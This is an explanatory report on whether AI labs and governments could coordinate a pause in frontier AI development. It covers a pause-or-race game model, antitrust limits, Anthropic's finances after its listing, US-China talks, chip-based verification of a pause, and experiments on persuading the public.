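A simple game shows how rivals' behaviour can outweigh a lab's fears. Suppose two labs must each choose to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means a better outcome for the lab making the choice.

| Lab's choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

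If both labs pause, each gets a payoff of 3, because they have time to make their models safer. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 because it wins the market, and the other gets 0.

Let *p* be the chance that the rival pauses. The lab can then expect:

- Pause: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*
- Race: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1

Racing is better by one point whatever the value of *p*. Both labs therefore race and get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

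Now suppose that each lab also fears what would happen if it won the race with an unsafe model. Racing alone is then worth only 2, and the expected result of racing falls:

- Race: 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = *p* + 1

Pausing is worth 3*p* to the lab and racing is worth *p* + 1, where *p* is the chance that its rival will pause, so pausing is better when *p* is greater than one half. If the lab thinks that chance is 40%, pausing is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so it races. At 60%, pausing is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6, so it pauses. The lab is equally afraid of the technology in both cases, so a leader can sincerely fear it and keep building because she doubts that her rivals will stop.

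A lab has more reason to keep building when it has more rivals. Suppose it has four, and a pause fails if any one of them races. If each rival has an 80% chance of pausing and they decide independently, the chance that all four pause is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The lab would still race, even though it expects each rival to pause.

### What law and verification would change

A legal penalty makes racing less attractive. In the first version of the game, a penalty worth more than one point makes pausing better regardless of what the rival does. If regulators caught only half of the labs that broke the law, the penalty would have to be worth more than two points. In the second version, even an expected penalty of half a point makes pausing better once *p* exceeds one quarter instead of one half. Each lab also has more reason to expect its rivals to pause, because they face the same penalty.

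In the first version, verification alone would not help, because a lab that knew its rival had paused would still get 4 by racing and only 3 by pausing. Verification would help only if each lab could quickly see that the other had restarted and respond by restarting too. Neither could then race alone for long, so the choice would be between both pausing, for 3 each, and both racing, for 1 each. In the second version, verification could be enough, because a lab that is confident its rival has paused wants to pause as well.

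OpenAI says that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, so it doesn't know *p*. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in checking that labs keep their commitments. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. According to Global News, METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Rivals can use such findings to tell whether a lab is really slowing down.

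But the evaluators' access may be too limited. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs have not given evaluators everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, a power METR lacks.

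The labs would also need to agree on what to measure. A data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* Pachocki proposed in November that labs use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

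As a first step, OpenAI published log-perplexity scores for its models. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The company said a model at about 0.76 had begun to solve open problems in mathematics, and it expected further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's Pachocki accepted that publishing the scores would help competitors. Labs also test on different data, and a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer without improving its score. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* found no sign that another developer had agreed to the plan.

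Real labs also differ from each other more than the two in the game do. A company that is behind gains more from racing while the leader pauses, because it can catch up. According to The New Indian Express, a preprint from Belgium's KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute includes the size of the gap between competitors in its model of a race. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the lagging competitor speeds up. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore need more reassurance about smaller labs than about each other.

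### Investors, share offerings and staff equity

Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, raising $81.3 billion in the largest share offering on record. SpaceX, which includes Musk's AI business, had listed in June. OpenAI postponed its listing, and Altman argued that going public now would be ill-advised, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday*.

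Public investors have little formal power over Anthropic. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, and a separate trust elects four of its seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Shareholders who wanted faster releases could sell their shares but not replace the management. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

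Anthropic's spending obligations limit it more than shareholders' votes do. It has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $67.8 billion annualized. If sales stopped growing, the payments due in the next year would take slightly more than a year's revenue, and the total commitment would take more than 13 years' revenue.

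Anthropic could survive a six-week delay, because it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing. It could also sell existing models while training was on hold. But a halt of several years would leave it paying for a huge amount of computing power while competitors might be selling better models. These spending commitments partly explain why Anthropic keeps building, but it is still responsible for that choice because it made the commitments itself.

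Investors apparently did not punish the delay. The share price rose by about 10% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced it, but some funds had to buy the stock that day because an index provider was adding it to its global indexes. Tech Trenches also reports that the company's prospectus warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

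Employees who own shares have a similar interest. Anthropic's staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, but most must keep the rest for up to 180 days, until about the middle of May 2027. The co-founders may have to wait a year. A long pause could reduce the value of these shares before employees can sell them. This incentive is documented, but its effect on employees' opinions is unknown. More than a thousand employees across the industry still signed a letter that could have slowed their employers' growth.

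### Antitrust limits on a joint pause

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Companies that agree to delay their products can look like a cartel that restricts supply to keep prices high. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output or innovation. A law that protects some joint research would only partly cover such an agreement. Directors would also have to consider their duties to shareholders.

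Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

Companies also lack official guidance on which collaborations between competitors are safe from antitrust enforcement. The outgoing Biden administration withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that regulators had not replaced them by July 2026. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies worried that this would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers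 Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

Antitrust law helps explain why the labs have not signed an agreement with one another. But a company may lawfully delay its own product, so antitrust law doesn't explain why no lab has stopped training on its own. Labs may also lawfully ask Congress for a law that would slow them all. Amodei has done that, but OpenAI's November essay relied on shared standards and did not say how anyone would enforce them.

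### The belief that a careful lab should stay in front

Amodei also believes that Anthropic makes AI safer by competing. In his November essay he describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy a leading lab's good practices. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Those companies then take more interest in the practice, he says, because they want to recruit the same people. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators after Anthropic had done so fits this account, although the attack on Hugging Face had already given OpenAI its own reason to accept scrutiny.

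The strategy works best for a company in the lead, but Amodei acknowledges that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. A lab that tries to set an example by building the best model gives its rivals a reason to build a better one. Mowshowitz accepts that the recruiting effect is real, but he thinks even Anthropic's practices are far from safe enough, so spreading them doesn't justify speeding up the race. He also points out that Amodei himself says a lab in second place can still influence others.

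Whether Anthropic should keep building frontier models depends partly on what would happen if it stopped. Stopping might make AI more dangerous if less careful labs took its place and built similar models a few months later, but it could help if investors and rivals slowed down too. Nobody has tested this, because no leading lab has stopped.

Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build it safely or how the company would discover that it could not. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. Amodei's September essay included a full pause as the most ambitious of four possible agreements with China, according to The New Indian Express. If authoritarian states joined a pause, his November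 objection that they must not build AI first would no longer apply, though his other two objections, that AI has benefits and that it can be made safe, would remain.

### Are the calls for regulation self-serving?

Some critics say that the leading labs want regulation because it would hurt their competitors more. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), an Italian opinion article, calls this "raising rivals' costs". A company accepts a burden voluntarily, then asks the government to impose it on everyone else. Anthropic did this with embedded evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That $200 million a year is about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but it could exceed a new company's entire budget.

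How much a rule protects the leading labs from competition depends on which companies it covers. Amodei wants rules for "all US frontier AI companies", and a company training models at that level already spends billions. A start-up that only uses those models would not need to hire evaluators. Limits on the pace of progress would restrict the leading labs first and might let others catch up. But such limits could still keep the leading labs ahead if newcomers had to meet expensive requirements before reaching the same level.

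The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence. It says METR receives some funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. A personal connection does not show that METR's findings are biased, but it is a reason for a government, rather than the labs, to choose the evaluators.

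Others think the warnings are advertising. Trent calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department, since calling a product dangerously powerful also tells customers that it is powerful. The timing encourages this suspicion, as Amodei published his first essay two months before Anthropic's listing and his second eleven days after it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the concern may be genuine but thinks the industry should not regulate itself. Karpf has also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing.

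The timing of Amodei's warnings is weak evidence about his motive, because his concern long predates the share offering. He was working on AI risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed, and asked a Senate committee for testing and auditing in 2023. He could have believed the warnings all along and also chosen a convenient moment to repeat them. Warning about losing control of AI could also put off investors when the company is about to sell shares.

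The details of his proposals are more informative. Companies that want regulation for their own protection usually seek a federal law that overrides stricter state rules, and protection from lawsuits if they comply. In his November essay, Amodei opposed both, arguing that states should remain free to go further than federal law in most areas and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from liability for harm. An X post apparently by Amodei, saved by The Code, also supports a standards body like the one Hassabis proposed, although Hassabis runs a competing lab. These positions could cost Anthropic money, but Amodei risks very little by stating them before Congress considers a bill.

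David Sacks, the former White House adviser, raised a different objection in August when he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are notorious for long queues. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks's objection is about whether licensing would work, so its strength doesn't depend on whether Amodei has anything to gain.

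A rule isn't necessarily bad because a lab leader who supports it would benefit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who support a rule on moral grounds and people who profit from it. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it brought them customers. The Baptists could still be right even though the bootleggers profited. Legislators can judge a proposed AI law by whom it would bind and who would enforce it, without first deciding what Amodei or Altman really believes.

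A lab's motives are hard to infer from its conduct. Anthropic, for example, will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build more capable ones, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The short wait could come from a company that cares mainly about its image and wants favourable headlines, or from one that sincerely wants everyone to slow down but would let its rivals pull ahead if it waited longer.

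## How does the race with China affect willingness to pause?

President Trump has opposed slowing AI because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times. Most Americans also want the United States to develop AI faster than China does. Yet most would accept a slowdown, and a majority reportedly want American labs to pause on their own until Congress acts. Research on climate agreements similarly found that people prefer other countries to join, but many would have their own country act even if others didn't. Governments have more reason than the public to resist a pause, because neither Washington nor Beijing has a proven way to check that the other has stopped training models.

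### The argument against pausing alone

If American labs stopped training more powerful models, Chinese labs could use the time to catch up and move ahead, and China would gain the economic and military benefits of better AI. A Chinese lab could also still build a system dangerous to Americans. A pause therefore protects the United States only if China pauses too, and Americans can count on that only if they can verify that it has. Chinese officials can reason the same way about American labs.

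In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), the blogger josefely explains this logic to people who want a slowdown for other reasons, such as protecting jobs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying restraint, adds that detecting cheating helps only if others can respond before the cheater gains a decisive lead.

How much a country would lose by pausing alone depends on its lead and the length of the pause. If American labs were eight months ahead and Chinese labs kept improving at their usual rate, a six-month pause would leave the Americans two months ahead, while a two-year pause would put them 16 months behind. The eight-month lead is hypothetical, and Chinese progress might slow without new American models to learn from. Chinese labs also have fewer chips. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *There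 is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that China as a whole has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would object even to a short pause. He calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, a smaller lead makes the United States less safe even if China never catches up.

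Some supporters of a pause reply that no country would win a race to build AI that nobody can control. If they are right, both governments have a reason to want a pause, but the United States pausing alone still wouldn't work. China would have to stop too, because a Chinese superintelligence would be as dangerous as an American one.

### What Americans say about competing with China

Most people in the September CBS News poll preferred a slowdown, but most also said the United States needed to develop AI faster than China. Someone can hold both views by assuming that China will slow down too, or that the American lead is large enough for the United States to slow down and stay ahead, but the poll had no question about these assumptions.

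In the AP-NORC poll that month, slightly under half of adults called competing with China a highly important goal for the government, while eight in ten said the same of human control, the Los Angeles Times reported. Republicans gave competition more weight than Democrats did. But respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

In Politico's September poll, which did mention a tradeoff, nearly half of 2024 Trump voters said the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. This group and the 44% who chose a pause add up to less than 100% of Trump voters, so they could be almost entirely different people. The groups could also overlap, if some Trump voters want a pause that other countries join.

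Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters. Eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Democrats and women were more likely to choose caution than Republicans and men, but a majority of every group chose it. Caution was easy to choose, because few people oppose being careful and a lab can be careful without pausing. Fewer voters might have chosen it if they had been told that China would take the lead as a result.

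In October 2026, CNBC reported the question from these polls that came closest to describing a pause by one country. Krueger cites it as showing that most Americans, including 70% of Democrats, support American AI companies pausing unilaterally until Congress acts. His article doesn't give the exact question or the result for Republicans. A pause "until Congress acts" also sounds short, and respondents may have expected it to end before China could catch up. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most Americans would reject any pause that China had not joined.

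### An experiment on arms-race messages

Politicians often describe AI as a race, so it is useful to know whether such messages change opinion. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, tested this in a survey of 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions in AI for uses such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and propaganda. The researchers then randomly assigned people to read no article or one of three short news articles:

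- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- The risk article warned that the arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

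Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages".

On average, people weakly agreed with both statements, one favoring cooperation and the other more military AI. Support for one barely predicted support for the other (the correlation was −0.05), so many people evidently did not see the two as alternatives.

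Only the risk article had a detectable effect. It reduced agreement with military investment but did not clearly increase agreement with cooperation. Zhang and Dafoe report the reduction as 27% in one place and call it slight in another. Both descriptions would fit a drop of 0.27 points on the agreement scale, which is a much smaller effect than losing 27% of supporters.

The nationalist article changed neither answer, perhaps because people had already heard its argument or because everyone had just read it in the introduction about an arms race. The common-humanity article also changed neither, although it carried the same warning as the risk article. Musk may have been more persuasive than Hawking, or the result may be due to chance. With three articles and two statements, the researchers made six comparisons. If each had a 5% chance of a false positive and they were independent, the chance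 of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

The experiment took place more than four years before ChatGPT, and its questions were about military spending, not stopping AI development. Still, it suggests that warning people about a race can reduce their support for racing without making them more willing to accept a deal with China. Campaigners for a mutual pause need people to support a deal too.

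### Do people want their country to match others?

Researchers have studied conditional cooperation much more closely on climate change than on AI. There, too, each country has a reason to let others bear the cost. In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) showed about 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States pairs of imaginary agreements and asked which they preferred. The agreements differed in their cost to households, how countries shared that cost, how many countries took part, how much of the world's emissions they covered, who monitored them and the size of the penalty for missing a target. The researchers varied these features at random so they could estimate the effect of each one separately.

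An agreement with 160 countries received roughly 15 percentage points more support than one with 20. Lower costs increased support, as did a small penalty for countries that missed their targets. These effects were similar in all four countries.

Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries for *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014). Few supported a rule under which their country would limit its use of fossil fuels if, and only if, other countries did the same. People were more willing to punish heavy polluters in other ways, such as economic sanctions or public criticism, especially if the polluter was violating a treaty.

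The two studies seem to disagree about how much other countries matter because they measured different things. A person can prefer an agreement with 160 countries because it would do more to limit warming, and still want her own country to cut emissions if the others refuse. Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer (2019) found more evidence of this in *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement*. In survey experiments in China and the United States, learning that other countries had broken their climate commitments did little to reduce people's support for the agreement.

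### How far climate research applies to AI

Wider participation would probably increase support for an AI pause too, because a pause that included China would be more effective and would leave the United States less exposed. The finding on penalties may also apply. American voters might accept a pause more readily if countries that broke it lost access to chips or faced tariffs.

Tingley and Tomz's main finding is less likely to apply to AI. A country that burns less coal slightly reduces global warming even if other countries don't cut back, and doing so doesn't give its rivals a weapon. If it stops training AI, it may only delay the danger until somebody else builds the same system, and its rival may become stronger in the meantime. People who would cut emissions alone may therefore refuse to pause AI alone, and the CBS finding that most Americans want to stay ahead of China is some evidence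 of this.

Researchers running climate surveys can also tell respondents roughly what an agreement would cost their household each month. Nobody can give a comparable figure for an AI pause, since it would have to include the value of medicines and inventions that might have come sooner without one. Cost was important to Bechtel and Scheve's respondents, so people might react strongly to whichever estimate they heard first.

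A pollster could test the effect of China's participation by telling a random half of respondents that China had agreed to pause and the other half that it had not. None of the competition questions described above were asked this way, so they can't show how many Americans would support a pause only if China paused too.

### What China has said

Chinese leaders talk about keeping AI under control, not about stopping its development. On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang presented safety as what allows a country to go faster, telling the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver cannot accelerate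 with confidence if the brakes don't work.

China's economic plans also depend on AI. Its "AI Plus" policy, published in August 2025, aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets are for using AI, so China could in principle meet them with existing models during a pause. But Nautilus notes that neither the Chinese nor the American government has agreed to slow AI through regulation.

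Some Chinese scientists have asked for firmer limits on AI. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, signed a joint statement with Western researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted a rule barring AI systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and help. Labs could follow that rule and still train more powerful models, as long as people stayed in charge of the work. The scientists were also not speaking for the Chinese government.

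China has reasons both to accept and to refuse a mutual pause. A pause would stop American labs from extending their lead, but it would also keep Chinese labs behind them for as long as it lasted. Which matters more to Beijing probably depends on whether it expects to catch up.

### The US-China dialogue in December 2026

After Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate texts they published. The White House text used Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese text called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

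On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. China objected and threatened countermeasures.

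Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported. This covers more than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that on the same day Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

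Nothing the two governments have announced would require a lab to stop training. The talks might still make a later pause easier, because officials who have compared safety tests would find it easier to agree on which models are dangerous. The chip restrictions could make a pause harder, because Chinese officials who think Washington is trying to hold China back may see an American proposal to pause as another attempt to do so.

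### Why it is hard to check a pause

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says inspectors could start by counting chips, because only a few companies have large amounts of computing power. But the same chips can do both training and inference (running a finished model to answer users), so during a pause inspectors would have to detect training while allowing inference.

Governments could let foreign inspectors see everything their chips do, but this might expose commercial and military secrets. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that this would also end the income from inference, so a lack of trust makes a pause much more expensive.

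*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* discusses two cheaper checks: unplugging some of the cables between racks of chips to slow training, and repeating a sample of the computations to confirm that they were inference. Its author knew of no prototype that performed well enough, so it was unclear whether governments could set up such checks quickly. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking only the overall split between training and inference would not catch a determined cheat.

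The time available to respond to cheating can also shrink during a pause. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. If a similar model takes 100,000 chips five months to train, a country with one million chips could train one in five months by secretly using 10% of them. If companies keep installing chips and the country has four million two years later, 10% would be 400,000 chips, and the same job would take about five and a half weeks. *Agreements Have a Clock* makes the general point that when computing power keeps growing, a secret project can pass the frozen frontier sooner, even if both countries' models were equally good when the pause began.

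### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Krueger and Fithian, proposed a "hardwired pause" in which chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train advanced models and make inference-only chips instead. Inference-only chips can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Designers can leave out or restrict operations needed for training but not for inference. They could also make the chips run only approved models.

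Some existing chips go further and have one model's numbers built into their circuits. Few companies want these chips today because new models soon make them outdated. A pause would remove that drawback, according to *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by Fithian and two of the other researchers, the economist Barry Eichengreen and the philosopher Wesley Holliday.

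Governments would register existing training chips and have inspectors check their use until inference-only chips replaced them. The pause might last about ten years. Scientists could keep some training chips at internationally supervised sites for research they declared in advance.

The plan relies on the fact that only a few companies can supply the equipment for making advanced chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and it buys their mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Existing chips are expensive and leave a trail of sales and tax records. Krueger says the researchers' analysis suggests governments could find and control more than 99.9% of these chips.

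If the plan worked, it would address much of the China argument. Americans would not need to trust Chinese promises, because China would have too few training chips to build a better model in secret, and smuggled inference-only chips would not help it do so. Labs could keep earning money from existing models, so the pause would cost less than switching the chips off. The time available to detect cheating would also grow as old chips left service, instead of shrinking as in the earlier example.

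### Objections to the hardwired pause

The first few years would be the most vulnerable because training chips would still fill the world's data centres. Fithian acknowledges in Nautilus that researchers are still developing the tools to check them, but he thinks a violation large enough to matter would be hard to hide because it would use so many chips for so long.

More efficient training could weaken that defence. If the world had 10 million training chips and governments found 99.9% of them, 10,000 would remain hidden. Training another Astra would take 500,000 chip-months, so the hidden chips would need 50 months. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, after two years the same chips would need less than six months (50 ÷ 3²). These rates are only an illustration, and a cheat would need more computing power than this to go beyond Astra. A pause would also slow efficiency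 gains, because researchers need training chips to test better methods. Eichengreen and his co-authors accept that violations could become easier to hide and that the pace of efficiency gains would affect how long a pause could last.

Inference-only chips would not completely freeze AI's abilities, because programmers could still let a finished model reason for longer or combine many copies of it into a team of agents. Someone who thinks models are already dangerous would need other rules as well. The companies that own the approved models could also become protected monopolies, as Mint warns, unless governments limited their market power.

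American export controls may gradually weaken the plan's main advantage by encouraging China to build its own supply chain. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they could legally buy because China wanted to develop its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind. Fithian agrees that China still needs foreign parts. If it stopped needing them, inspectors would have to rely much more on access to Chinese factories, which only Beijing could grant.

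The plan also assumes that both governments would want to pause if each could confirm that the other was pausing. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part, although a severe cyberattack could quickly change what policymakers consider reasonable. He suggests that the United States could pause alone for a while, which might interest China in an agreement. People who cite China as a reason not to pause object to this, but a pause of a few months would risk much less of the American lead than one lasting ten years.

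## Which messages change the public's mind?

A single message usually moves support for a policy by a few percentage points, and at least half of the effect fades within ten days. Stories about AI causing human extinction make people somewhat more worried about it, but Americans say messages about jobs and children are more likely to make them act. None of the tests of AI messages described here measured support for a pause, so campaigners know more about how to worry people than how to persuade them that labs should pause. Trump's opposition could affect public opinion more than any argument, because voters often adopt the position of a leader they trust.

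### What persuasion experiments usually find

Researchers measure persuasion by showing a message to a randomly chosen group and comparing their opinions with those of people who did not see it. A 2019 draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, by the political scientist Alexander Coppock, draws on many such experiments, including his own. An opinion article, a video advertisement or a summary of a scientific finding typically moved opinion by about five percentage points. Ten days later, between a third and a half of that effect remained.

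The book's title refers to groups that disagree about a policy but whose views shift in the same direction by similar amounts. In one experiment, Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby had some Americans read an article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat income tax. Both Republicans and Democrats who read it became more favourable to the tax, by half a point to one point on a seven-point scale, but the parties still disagreed about as much as before.

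If arguments about AI move everyone equally, arguing for a pause is unlikely to harden its opponents. Coppock (2021), in a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, contends that the best-known evidence of arguments hardening opponents came from weak research designs. But moving everyone equally would also leave the gap between Trump voters and Harris voters unchanged.

A message changes national opinion less than it changes the opinions of the people it reaches. If a campaign reached half of all voters with an argument that raised their support by five points, national support would rise by 2.5 points, and only about one point would remain ten days later. By comparison, two September polls on a pause differed by 20 points, largely because of how they worded their questions. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports a climate experiment with 2,588 people in which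 the effect of three messages lasted longer than the effect of one, but only in the short term.

Some messages work much better than others, but it is hard to predict which. In 2018 and 2020, dozens of Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns paid the technology company Swayable to test their advertisements in randomised experiments. In the 2018 races, the average advertisement moved people's choice of candidate by 2.3 points. The standard deviation was 1.5 points, so an advertisement one standard deviation above average moved it by 3.8 points and one a standard deviation below moved it by 0.8. In the 2020 presidential race, the average effect was only 0.8 points.

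Consultants and academics have many theories about which features make an advertisement persuasive, such as new facts, emotional appeals or testimonials from ordinary people. Across 617 advertisements, these features explained very little about how persuasive an advertisement was, and patterns from 2018 did not hold in 2020. Advice on how to talk about AI could go out of date just as quickly, so a campaign would have to keep testing its messages.

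Opinion about a pause might be easier to move than people's choice of candidate, because fewer people have a settled view. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* cites an experiment published in 2000 in which one news story raised support for regulating hog farms by 24 points. Most people probably had no firm opinion about hog farms, and few have one about limits on training AI. But opponents of a pause can also sway unsettled opinion, and someone who changes her mind after one article may change it back after the next.

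### Do tailored messages and conversations work better?

Campaigns often tailor a message to the person receiving it. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on about 3,700 Americans. They used the AI model GPT-4 to try to change participants' views on immigration in one experiment and on teachers' political views in the classroom in the other. Some participants read a general argument, and others read one that GPT-4 had written around their own traits and beliefs. Two more groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which argued directly with one group and encouraged the other to find their own reasons to reconsider. Two control groups provided a baseline.

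All four approaches moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than a single general argument, although the experiments were large enough to detect a two-point difference.

Conversation did better in Britain, where *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that talking with a model was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, and 52% more persuasive with a newer model. Those gains were 2.9 and 3.6 points, which implies that the written message shifted opinion by about seven points and the conversation by about ten. In one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. The British conversations could run to ten turns, which may explain part of the difference from Argyle and colleagues' result.

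Personal stories can also have large effects, at least on some subjects. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write about how an event would affect their own lives. Writing about a cyberattack on satellites increased support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations more than reading an expert's story did. For writing about medical care delayed by cuts to science funding, the advantage was only 0.16. People who knew little about science funding changed their views more than those who knew it well, so writing may have more effect when the subject is unfamiliar. However, the two experiments measured attitudes with different questions, which may also explain some of the gap between them.

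None of these experiments was about AI risk. Personal stories could plausibly make the danger feel closer, but each person spent about six minutes writing. A campaign could show many more people a plain argument in the same time, and Argyle and colleagues' results suggest the argument might be almost as persuasive.

### Extinction stories and present harms

Some critics fear that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and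 Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the three sets would differ only in content.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than extinction whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction thought present harms would have slightly less impact, but this result was borderline statistically significant and did not appear in the larger third experiment.

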